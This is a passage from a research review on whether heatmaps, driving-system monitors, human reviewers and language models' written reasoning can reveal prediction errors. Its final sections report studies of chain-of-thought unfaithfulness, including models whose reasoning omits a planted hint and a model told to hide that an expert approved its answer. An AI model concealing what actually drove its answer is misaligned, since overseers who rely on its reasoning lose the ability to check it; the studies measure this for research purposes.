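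Suppose a network predicts 100 enlarged hearts and 100 infiltrations, and every heart map has a higher enrichment than every infiltration map, but within each condition enrichment is unrelated to whether the prediction is right. If 60% of the heart predictions and 40% of the infiltration predictions are right, enrichment has a failure AUROC of 0.60. At a hospital where those two rates are swapped, the AUROC is 0.40.

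The results for single conditions suggest that much of the reversal arose this way. Chapagai and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each condition with at least 20 right and 20 wrong findings at a site. DenseNet's median AUROC was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 at VinDr-CXR, much closer together than the 0.484 and 0.618 for all conditions pooled. Enrichment did better than chance in three of the 20 combinations of condition and site, compared with 14 for the margin. Judging each map against others for the same condition might therefore prevent the harm, but enrichment would then do little to separate right findings from wrong ones.

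The mix of conditions may not be the whole explanation, because most of the estimates for single conditions are rough, with intervals about 0.2 wide. The two collections were also labeled differently. A program extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports and made mistakes, so some "false" findings at NIH are probably real disease that the labels missed, and their maps would look like those of correct findings. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on the labels. The Hanoi collection also contains only X-rays taken from back to front, while 38% of the NIH test images were taken from front to back.

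Labelled patients from Hanoi made it possible to give enrichment the right sign. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the formulas on each site's own data, the weight on enrichment for DenseNet at VinDr-CXR became strongly positive. Even then there was no clear improvement, as the gain was 0.0091 with an interval from −0.0080 to 0.0240.

Changes in the average heatmap were no better as a warning. DenseNet's maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six conditions at CheXpert and four of ten at VinDr-CXR, in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. But the network distinguished patients with and without each condition better at VinDr-CXR than at NIH, with an average AUROC of 0.893 against 0.829 for the same ten conditions. VinDr-CXR's cleaner labels probably explain some of the improvement. A hospital that saw its heatmaps drift would know that something about its images had changed,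 but not whether the diagnoses had become less reliable.

### The class score as the sum of a map

For a network like DenseNet, there is an exact relationship between a heatmap and the score it explains. The last filter layer has 1,024 filters, each of which gives a response at every position of a 10-by-10 grid. Call the response of filter *k* at position *u* A(k, u), and the number of positions *N*. The network averages each filter's responses over the grid, multiplies each average by a weight for class *c*, and adds a constant called the bias:

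z(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(k, c) × (1/N) Σᵤ A(k, u).

A class activation map applies the same weights at each position, before any averaging:

M(c, u) = Σₖ w(k, c) × A(k, u).

Adding up the map over all positions gives

Σᵤ M(c, u) = Σₖ w(k, c) Σᵤ A(k, u) = N × (z(c) − b(c)).

The map's total is therefore the class score minus its bias, multiplied by the number of positions. In this kind of network, Grad-CAM produces the same map, except that it scales the values by a constant and sets negative ones to zero. The heatmap shows the location of evidence already counted in the score, so it isn't an independent check on the diagnosis.

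The identity fixes the map's total but says nothing about where the evidence lies. In this invented example, the image has four cells and the chest covers two of them:

| | Chest, cell 1 | Chest, cell 2 | Outside, cell 3 | Outside, cell 4 | Score minus bias | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First X-ray | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second X-ray | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two X-rays have the same confidence score but different enrichment, so the location of the evidence could in principle reveal errors that the confidence score does not.

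In the actual data, enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin for positive findings, with correlations no stronger than 0.15. It therefore supplied separate information, but that information had little to do with whether the finding was right. Chapagai and colleagues argue that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the condition, and that this evidence lies in the chest just as it does for a true positive, as when the network mistakes a shadow on the lung for a tumour. The transformer doesn't average a grid of filter responses in this way, so the identity doesn't apply to it, yet enrichment failed there too.

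### Missed conditions

Enrichment was more informative when the network reported nothing and the risk was a missed condition. On NIH, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, in that order, enrichment for DenseNet had failure AUROCs of 0.351, 0.300 and 0.221. These values are below 0.5 because missed conditions tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives. Treating high enrichment as the warning sign would change the values to 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779.

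In many of these, the network detected evidence in the chest, but its score fell just below the threshold. The margin between the score and the threshold therefore already caught most of them, with failure AUROCs of 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842.

With the formula fitted at NIH, enrichment added at most 0.0076 for missed conditions. Refitting the formula with local labels raised the gain to 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at CheXpert, and to 0.024 for DenseNet at VinDr-CXR. The largest gain came where the margin was weakest, with a failure AUROC of 0.585. The refitted analyses were not part of the original plan, so their results need to be confirmed on other data.

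A hospital with labelled patients can use them to reset the model's decision threshold, which is simpler than checking heatmaps. At Stanford, DenseNet found only 0.8% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42.4% at NIH, although it still gave most patients with oedema higher scores than patients without it. The threshold from NIH was too high for the Stanford images, and lowering it would recover many of the missed cases without a heatmap check. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using the labels for thresholds and confidence scores first.

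### Checks against the diseased area

Enrichment is a coarse measure because a map that highlights the healthy lung gets a perfect score. It also doesn't capture disagreement between explanation methods, which was considerable. For DenseNet, the correlation between LIME's enrichment and that of the other two methods ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that such disagreement might work differently from enrichment as a warning, but they did not test this. No radiologists looked at the heatmaps, so the study covers only what a program can extract from them.

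In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) used a narrower target, the boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities on X-rays from VinDr-CXR. They took 1,528 saliency maps from three networks and measured how much of each map fell inside the boxes. Even for correct predictions, the average share inside the boxes was at most 15.3%.

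When a network named the wrong condition, its map still highlighted real abnormalities more than chance would predict. Checking the map's location cannot catch this kind of error, because the map highlights the diseased area even though the diagnosis is wrong. Maps also highlighted some abnormalities that the networks missed. For one network, a transformer, this happened in 51.4% of misses, including every enlarged heart it missed. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap with the boxes is not evidence of a correct diagnosis. They used a single collection and did not compare the maps with the networks' confidence.

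Whether a map highlights the right place also depends on the method that draws it, so the same prediction could pass a location check with one method and fail it with another. *endoExplain* (2026) examined colonoscopy images that a classifier had scored highly, and tested whether the peak of each map fell on the lesion. After adjustment for the score and the lesion's distance from the centre of the image, HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM, missed the lesion much less often than Grad-CAM did, while a third relative, Grad-CAM++, missed it more often. The methods still disagreed when the minimum score was raised from 0.80 to 0.95.

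A map can also hit a lesion without reflecting how the network made its prediction. In the same study, a fake map that always peaked at the centre of the image missed 76.1% of the small lesions but only 18.5% of the large ones, because large lesions tend to cover the centre.

In medicine, the closest result to a positive one for combining maps with confidence comes from a 2026 preprint by Ademola and Bodhani on when a chest X-ray system should hand a case to a person. According to Chapagai and colleagues, the preprint combined explanation quality with confidence within one dataset and found marginal gains. In Chapagai and colleagues' own study, the weight of enrichment changed sign between hospitals, so a small gain within one dataset is a poor guide to results elsewhere.

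Saliency maps can also look similar across groups of patients when the network's accuracy differs between them. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, studied a network that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The network found 77% of the cases among patients of Indian origin and 54% among white patients, yet the average maps for the two groups were very similar. They compared only the maps of correct predictions, so the missed cases could still have had unusual maps.

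### Self-driving cars

Saliency checks have had more success in driving, but often against weak baselines. A steering network outputs an angle instead of class probabilities, so it has no softmax score to use as a confidence measure. Researchers have to build a measure separately, which the early studies did not do.

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict a steering network's error from its saliency map. They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe. They compared this second network with one trained to predict the error from the camera images.

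| Steering angle | Unsafe errors caught from saliency maps | Caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on nearly straight roads. But Mohseni and colleagues, who call their results preliminary, do not report how many false alarms each version raised, so the version that used the maps may have caught more errors partly by giving more warnings.

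Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a typicality check that needs no examples of failures:

1. While a car drives normally in a simulator, the program computes a saliency map for each camera frame.
2. It reduces each map to one number, such as its average brightness or how much it has changed since the previous frame.
3. It takes the highest number in each short stretch of driving.
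4. It sets a threshold that about 95% of the normal stretches stay below.
5. On later drives, it gives a warning when a stretch exceeds the threshold.

The researchers tested it on 349 occasions when the car left the road. Some happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, which were absent from the steering network's training data. In the others, the weather was normal but they had deliberately damaged the network, for instance by training it on wrong labels.

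They scored the warnings with F3, which combines precision *P* (the share of warnings that are right) and recall *R* (the share of failures caught), and gives far more weight to recall:

F3 = 10 × P × R / (9 × P + R).

A monitor that catches 90% of failures and is right in half of its warnings scores 83%. The version of ThirdEye that tracks changes between maps averaged 85%. SelfOracle, which uses only the camera images and warns when they are unlike those from normal driving, averaged 57%. ThirdEye caught 99% of the failures on average, but more than half of its warnings were false.

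Two years later, two of the same researchers took part in a tougher test. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) added two measures of the network's uncertainty. One runs a network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the steering angle varies. The other trains several networks separately and measures how much they disagree. The table gives F3 scores, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

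| Monitor | Extreme conditions | Milder weather | Damaged networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye (saliency maps) | 66% | 47% | 84% | 66% |
| SelfOracle (camera images) | 92% | 76% | 57% | 75% |
| One network, 32 random runs | 71% | 67% | 90% | 76% |
| Five networks | 87% | 89% | 93% | 90% |
| Fifty networks | 100% | 90% | 93% | 94% |

ThirdEye and SelfOracle swapped places in the ranking between the two studies. Grewal and colleagues used 265 failures, matched the length of each stretch to the recording's actual frame rate, and set a stricter threshold for SelfOracle than before. A result that depends this much on such settings is fragile. ThirdEye was also by far the slowest monitor, taking 105 times as long per image as the groups of networks.

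The maps kept an advantage over the camera images only on the damaged networks. This makes sense, because the road and weather looked normal and the fault was in the network, where only a monitor with access to the network could detect it. Disagreement between networks still scored higher than the maps, but that comparison is less direct because Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the uncertainty measures and applied them to recordings of earlier drives. When a damaged network had been driving, the new networks were apparently responding to the images its mistakes produced, such as a car drifting towards the verge, and not to the damage itself.

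None of these studies tested whether saliency maps add anything once a good measure of uncertainty is available. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on driving systems' internal activations. Earlier studies had found that these activations can predict failures but rarely tested whether they add anything to what a monitor can already learn from the car's motion and planned path.

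## Whether people can spot errors from explanations

Many early proposals left the comparison to people, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow classifier. In most experiments since then, people have been poor at using explanations to spot individual wrong predictions.

### Accepting wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of explanation for image classifiers in *HIVE*. These were Grad-CAM; BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of an image and shows where it lies; ProtoPNet, which matches parts of the image to patches from training images; and ProtoTree, which arranges such matches in a decision tree. For each test, 50 people recruited online looked at predictions one at a time, with explanations, and rated their confidence in each prediction.

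The last column of the table gives the failure AUROC when their answers are used as a pass-or-fail check. This is the average of the share of correct predictions accepted and the share of wrong predictions rejected.

| Images and explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.53 |
| CUB, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.59 |
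| CUB, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.60 |
| CUB, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.51 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every test. Their confidence was almost unrelated to how well a Grad-CAM map covered the object, which is what automated heatmap scoring measures.

Participants saw no confidence scores or class names. Kim and colleagues hid the names so that people would have to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge. But it is hard to judge whether a beak is a good reason for a label without knowing the label. The experiment therefore shows that explanations for wrong predictions seldom look wrong in themselves, but it didn't test how well a bird expert would do with the names.

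In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels of the same image and tried to choose the correct label. With Grad-CAM on CUB, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%. When asked instead which label the classifier had predicted, they answered correctly 69.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. The heatmaps helped them somewhat in identifying the classifier's prediction, but barely helped them find the correct label when that prediction was wrong.

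### Adding an explanation to a confidence score

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people whether a classifier's labels were right, using ImageNet photographs and a harder set with 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the image, the label, its definition, the classifier's confidence score and three typical examples of the class. Some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images with the same label. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

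| Shown in addition to confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, another heatmap method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Showing people similar images helped them spot errors on ImageNet but made them worse at it on the dog images. Grad-CAM made little difference on either. Two thirds of the classifier's labels in this test were wrong, and half of those errors occurred because the researchers had altered the images to fool it, so these percentages don't represent everyday use.

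The researchers also reweighted the results for unaltered images to match how often easy and hard cases occur in the full collections. They compared people with a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence threshold. On ImageNet, the program judged 80.8% of labels correctly. People judged 84.8% correctly with only the confidence score and up to 88.8% with heatmaps. But people shown a heatmap made without the classifier still beat the program by at least about six points, so some of the gain over the confidence score alone did not come from explaining the prediction.

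On the dog images, the program was right 81.1% of the time and people about 76%, with or without heatmaps. Most people can recognise the everyday objects in ImageNet, which gives them information that the classifier's confidence lacks, but few can tell 120 dog breeds apart, and the heatmaps didn't make up for that.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found a similar contrast with a different kind of model. Confidence scores made people trust high-confidence predictions more than low-confidence ones, but explanations did not. If anything, people's decisions were slightly less accurate with explanations. Confidence scores didn't improve decisions either, because people could not tell which of the predictions with similar confidence were wrong.

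### Overlooking bad explanations

People may also fail to react to a plainly bad explanation. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of faces in photographs. Most groups saw a model's guess first. Some also saw a saliency map, which was either that model's own, one from another model trained to rely on the background, or a random pattern that avoided the face.

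People's guesses were off by an average of 10.0 years without the model and 8.4 years when they saw its guess. When they also saw an explanation, the average error was 8.0 years with the real maps, 8.5 with the background maps and 8.7 with the random maps. None of the maps significantly changed accuracy or trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's. When asked how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were, people rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 and the real ones 5.4.

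Ignoring the bad maps did little harm in this experiment because the predictions shown with them still came from the good model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on cases of acute respiratory failure, using some models whose predictions were bad too. These models had a deliberate bias, such as predicting pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for that model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

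The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without a model. The table shows how it changed.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but even the upper end of the interval leaves a substantial loss. Like the snow classifier, these models made predictions for bad reasons, but here the people checking them knew the subject and the bad reasons were visible on the screen.

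Two smaller medical studies had similar results. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), six radiologists judged 36 lung nodules with the help of a model that was wrong on half of them. The radiologists' confidence in the model's wrong predictions tended to rise as they saw more explanation, though six people are too few to be sure. A 2026 literature review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and to only 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps.

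### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that most of these explanations failed because they describe how a model reached its answer, whereas a user needs to know whether the answer is right. An explanation helps with a decision only if it makes the answer easier to verify.

Their main example is a maze. If a model predicts only that there is a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the path, the person can just check whether the path crosses a wall. Even a weak model can be useful if a person can always tell from its explanations whether it is right. Suppose the person alone is right 80% of the time and the model only 10%. The person can accept the model's correct answers and work out the other 90% alone, for a total accuracy of 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%.

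A heatmap or a list of important words rarely lets a person check whether an answer is right. Even when it reveals a bad reason, the answer may be right, so the person still has to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning largely irrelevant to a single decision. For example, a path through a maze proves that there is a way out even if the model found its answer another way.

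Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier results, looking for cases where a person and a model together did better than either alone. This happened in all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the model's prediction. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the model's recommendations and confidence scores were enough without explanations. The match looks almost too neat, and Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known. But later experiments can test the predictions that follow from their argument.

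### Evidence from language models

People should be able to spot errors in explanations of school mathematics, because they can check each step. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 people worked solutions to word problems, most with a deliberate error. People detected more errors when the same reasoning was presented in a format that was easier to check. With plain text, they detected 73.5% of errors and took 65 seconds per problem. With an interactive diagram that linked each quantity to the ones it came from, they detected 85.6% and took 58 seconds. Two other interactive formats, one with highlighted steps and one resembling computer code, had detection rates of 80.6% and 82.5%.

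However, people may not choose the format that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people examples of GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. Some examples contained a deliberate error. In the most popular format, a plan came before the steps that carried it out. People located 57.1% of the errors in this format and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct examples. With plain step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 95.5% and 7.7%. Each person judged each format only once, so the difference in false alarms reflects only a few answers.

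Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used harder problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and would understand the subject but seldom be able to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
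|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether the answer is right or wrong. Their figures for the one-sided argument fit this conclusion, but the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the two-sided argument noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, and even that seven-point drop could be due to chance, because each figure rests on about 100 judgements. People called the one-sided argument helpful more often than any other explanation, although it led them to accept the most wrong answers.

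Experts who read detailed reasoning did not clearly reject more errors either. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, most with advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time without it, although Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes.

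Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. An advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant among the cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format. The radiologists also followed correct advice more often when they saw the reasoning. A ranked list of five diagnoses was worse, because they followed the first suggestion in at least 63% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong.

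*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with AI partners and saw both confidence scores and explanations. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. The confidence score only weakly predicted whether people switched.

### What a program could take over

Automating the check would solve some of these problems. A program can apply the same rule to every heatmap, so it could have flagged the biased pneumonia model for relying on bones. But it would have flagged that model's correct predictions too. And where explanations for right and wrong predictions look alike, as they mostly did in *HIVE*, a program can do better than people only if it can measure a difference they can't see.

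Explanations that can be verified are better suited to automation. A program can test whether a path crosses a wall, whether a quotation appears in the source or whether a sum is correct. Norelli and colleagues' rule game worked for this reason. Such tests are often better at confirming an answer than at refuting it. For example, a maze may still have a way out even if the path given as an explanation crosses a wall. A prediction that a photograph shows a wolf has no comparable explanation for a program to check.

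Another language model asked to read the explanation can have the same problem as people. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a judge of answers to factual questions. It accepted 57.8% of the answers without seeing the reasoning behind them, though only 23.2% were right, and it accepted even more after reading the reasoning. Weak judges also accepted more answers after reading the reasoning when half the answers were wrong, possibly because reasoning can stay consistent after an early mistake.

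## Whether a language model's written reasoning reveals its errors

When a language model writes out its reasoning, every answer comes with an explanation that a program can read, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. A mismatch check compares the explanation with other evidence, such as the model's activations or its response to altered steps, and flags the answer if they don't match. As with heatmaps, this finds errors only if mismatches are more common among wrong answers than right ones.

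### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

Researchers often test written reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a remark such as "I think the answer is C", and pick out the cases where the answer changes to C. If the reasoning then doesn't mention the remark, it leaves out something that affected the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it changed the answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so the result of a check also depends on which text it reads.

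*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In its experiments, models answer the same hinted question many times, and the paper measures how often at least one of several reasoning texts mentions the hint. With a hint attributed to a professor, this rate rose to almost 90% for one small model given 16 attempts but stayed below 50% for two others. With two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

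Leaving out a hint doesn't make an answer wrong. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, took mathematics problems that two models had got wrong and hinted at the right answer. They collected 255 cases where the model then gave that answer without mentioning the hint. All 255 count as unfaithful under the hint test, and a check that flagged them would flag only right answers. (The hint wasn't always needed, since a fresh attempt without it solved 59% of these problems.)

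Reasoning can also contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that miscalculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to add up the sides without mentioning the change. A check that flags every answer with a wrong step would flag this correct answer.

### Confidence in a written answer

The probability of the final answer is a weaker baseline for written reasoning than for an image classifier, because it depends on the reasoning the model has already written. A model that has just written "7 × 14 = 98" is likely to give 98 a high probability, even if it shouldn't have multiplied those numbers.

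Researchers therefore also use the probability of the whole text, or have the model answer the question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If three of five attempts end in 147, that answer gets a score of 60%. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 200 mathematics problems. Agreement among five answers had a failure AUROC of 0.823, against 0.676 for the probability of the text. Measuring agreement takes five times as much computation, but a mismatch check can also take a lot, so agreement is a fair baseline for it. Few studies of mismatches include either method as a baseline.

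### Ways to measure a mismatch

One common test deletes the written steps one at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes:

S = (1/T) Σ |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except *i*)|, where the sum runs over the *T* steps.

Suppose an answer has a probability of 90% after three written steps. Removing only the first step lowers it to 88%, removing only the second to 60%, and removing only the third to 87%. The changes are 2, 30 and 3 percentage points, so their average, *S*, is about 0.12. People usually take a low score to mean that the answer did not come from the written steps.

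But a model may also give the same answer because it can easily reconstruct the missing step. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found strong evidence of this when they altered steps instead of deleting them. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put a mistake into one step, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. The last column shows how often the model then answered wrongly.

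| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answer after the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mistakes in GSM8K were changed numbers or operations, while those in the other two collections were changed statements. To separate the type of mistake from difficulty, Jia and Mu also tested changed statements on GSM8K, which led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and changed numbers on harder arithmetic, which led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the type of mistake. A test that takes an unchanged answer after such a mistake as a sign of unfaithfulness will flag many answers to easy questions, and those answers are mostly right.

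Another measure uses feature attributions, which estimate how much each word of the input contributed to an output. It calculates these for the answer and for the written explanation, then correlates the two sets of numbers. Suppose a model labels a film review "negative" and explains that the plot is dull. If "dull" has a high attribution for both the label and the explanation, the correlation will be high. If the label depended mainly on the director's name while the explanation depended on "dull", the correlation will be low. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroFaith* that this measure ignores what the explanation means. An explanation can draw on the same words as the answer and still misdescribe their role.

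Bhan and colleagues instead look in the model's activations for the ideas mentioned in the explanation. This is the most direct comparison of the text with the model's internal workings. Their results appear below.

### Unfaithful reasoning among right and wrong answers

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) is a collection of reasoning by four language models on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. People labelled each piece of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues counted the labels as follows:

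| Reasoning | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 682 | 281 |
| Unfaithful | 107 | 233 |

Unfaithful reasoning was more common among wrong answers (45%) than right ones (14%). Flagging every answer with unfaithful reasoning would give a failure AUROC of 0.66. Accuracy would be 71% on the unflagged answers, compared with 61% on all answers.

This probably overstates what such a check could do, because the people who labelled the reasoning may have known which answers were wrong. An automatic check would not have that information. Angdembay and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each question and response and rate how unfaithful the reasoning was. Its ratings predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684, but it may have detected some errors by solving the problems itself. The researchers did not compare its ratings with token probabilities or with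 agreement between repeated answers.

The step-deletion score was lowest for right answers with faithful reasoning. Across the two models with published scores, it averaged 0.23 for these answers, 0.41 for right answers with unfaithful reasoning, 0.37 for wrong answers with faithful reasoning, and 0.40 for wrong answers with unfaithful reasoning. A check that flagged low scores would therefore flag mostly right answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that, as in the altered-step experiment, a model that can really solve a problem can recover from a missing step. Flagging high scores instead might catch errors, but it might only pick out hard questions, where confidence may already be low.

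*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* uses a more refined measure, which separates an answer's dependence on the steps that logically support it from its dependence on everything else:

1. A language model works out which earlier steps are needed to derive each step and the answer.
2. A program hides the steps that aren't needed and measures how much the model's predictions change. This is *D₁*.
3. It then hides the needed steps too and measures the further change. This is *D₂*.
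4. The unfaithfulness is *D₁* / (*D₁* + *D₂*).

If hiding the unneeded steps changes the predictions by 0.1 and hiding the needed ones changes them by a further 1.9, the unfaithfulness is 0.1 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 5%.

The researchers gave a model its own earlier answer, said that an expert had approved it, and told the model not to mention this. The measured unfaithfulness of the final answer rose, as it should, from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and from 2.9% to 6.2% on Omni-MATH-2, a harder collection.

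Unfaithfulness had no consistent link with wrong answers across three question sets and five models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The table converts the published effect sizes for the largest model, Qwen3-30B, into failure AUROCs, with high values treated as the warning sign. The questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining several facts.

| Questions | Unfaithfulness of the answer | Unfaithfulness of all the reasoning | Answer's dependence on its supporting steps (*D₂*) |
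|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

As predictors of errors, both kinds of unfaithfulness fall on either side of chance. The best predictor was dependence on the supporting steps, which the measure counts as faithful. In the step-deletion scores, wrong answers also depended more on the written steps than right answers did. The effect was weaker in the other four models and almost vanished in some settings.

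Unfaithful answers tended to be more uncertain. The rank correlation between an answer's unfaithfulness and the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. Checking for unfaithfulness would therefore partly repeat information already in the token probabilities. The paper relates unfaithfulness to uncertainty and to correctness separately, so it doesn't show whether unfaithfulness helps identify errors beyond what token probabilities can do alone. It also doesn't use agreement between repeated answers as a baseline.

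The human labels and this measure may disagree because they capture different things. A person may call a muddled argument for a wrong answer unfaithful, even if the model's answer depended on every step of it. *FaithCoT-Bench* also compared whole models and collections, and found that higher accuracy does not necessarily come with more faithful reasoning.

### Comparing an explanation with the input

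Some checks test whether an explanation fits the text the model was given, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022), Ye and Durrett gave language models a few worked examples with explanations, then had them answer new questions and explain the answers. They judged an explanation factual if the input supported it, and consistent if it led logically to the answer.

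Suppose a passage says that Marie Curie studied in Paris. The explanation "Curie studied in Zurich, so the answer is Zurich" is consistent but not factual. Ye and Durrett found that unreliable explanations were more likely to accompany wrong answers, and that factuality in particular was a sign of correctness. They used features that approximate factuality to adjust InstructGPT's predictions, which improved its performance on all their datasets. This was an early sign that a written explanation can help detect errors even when nobody knows whether it is faithful.

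Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, trained a simple linear classifier on labelled texts and found the five words in each new text that most supported the classifier's label and the five that most opposed it. The language model DeepSeek-R1 labelled the same texts and explained its labels. The table shows the average share of these supporting and opposing words that appeared in the model's explanations.

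| Texts | Supporting words, right labels | Supporting words, wrong labels | Opposing words, right labels | Opposing words, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| News articles | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

When DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, its explanations mentioned fewer supporting words and more opposing ones. The pattern held with a second type of linear classifier and with three or seven words instead of five.

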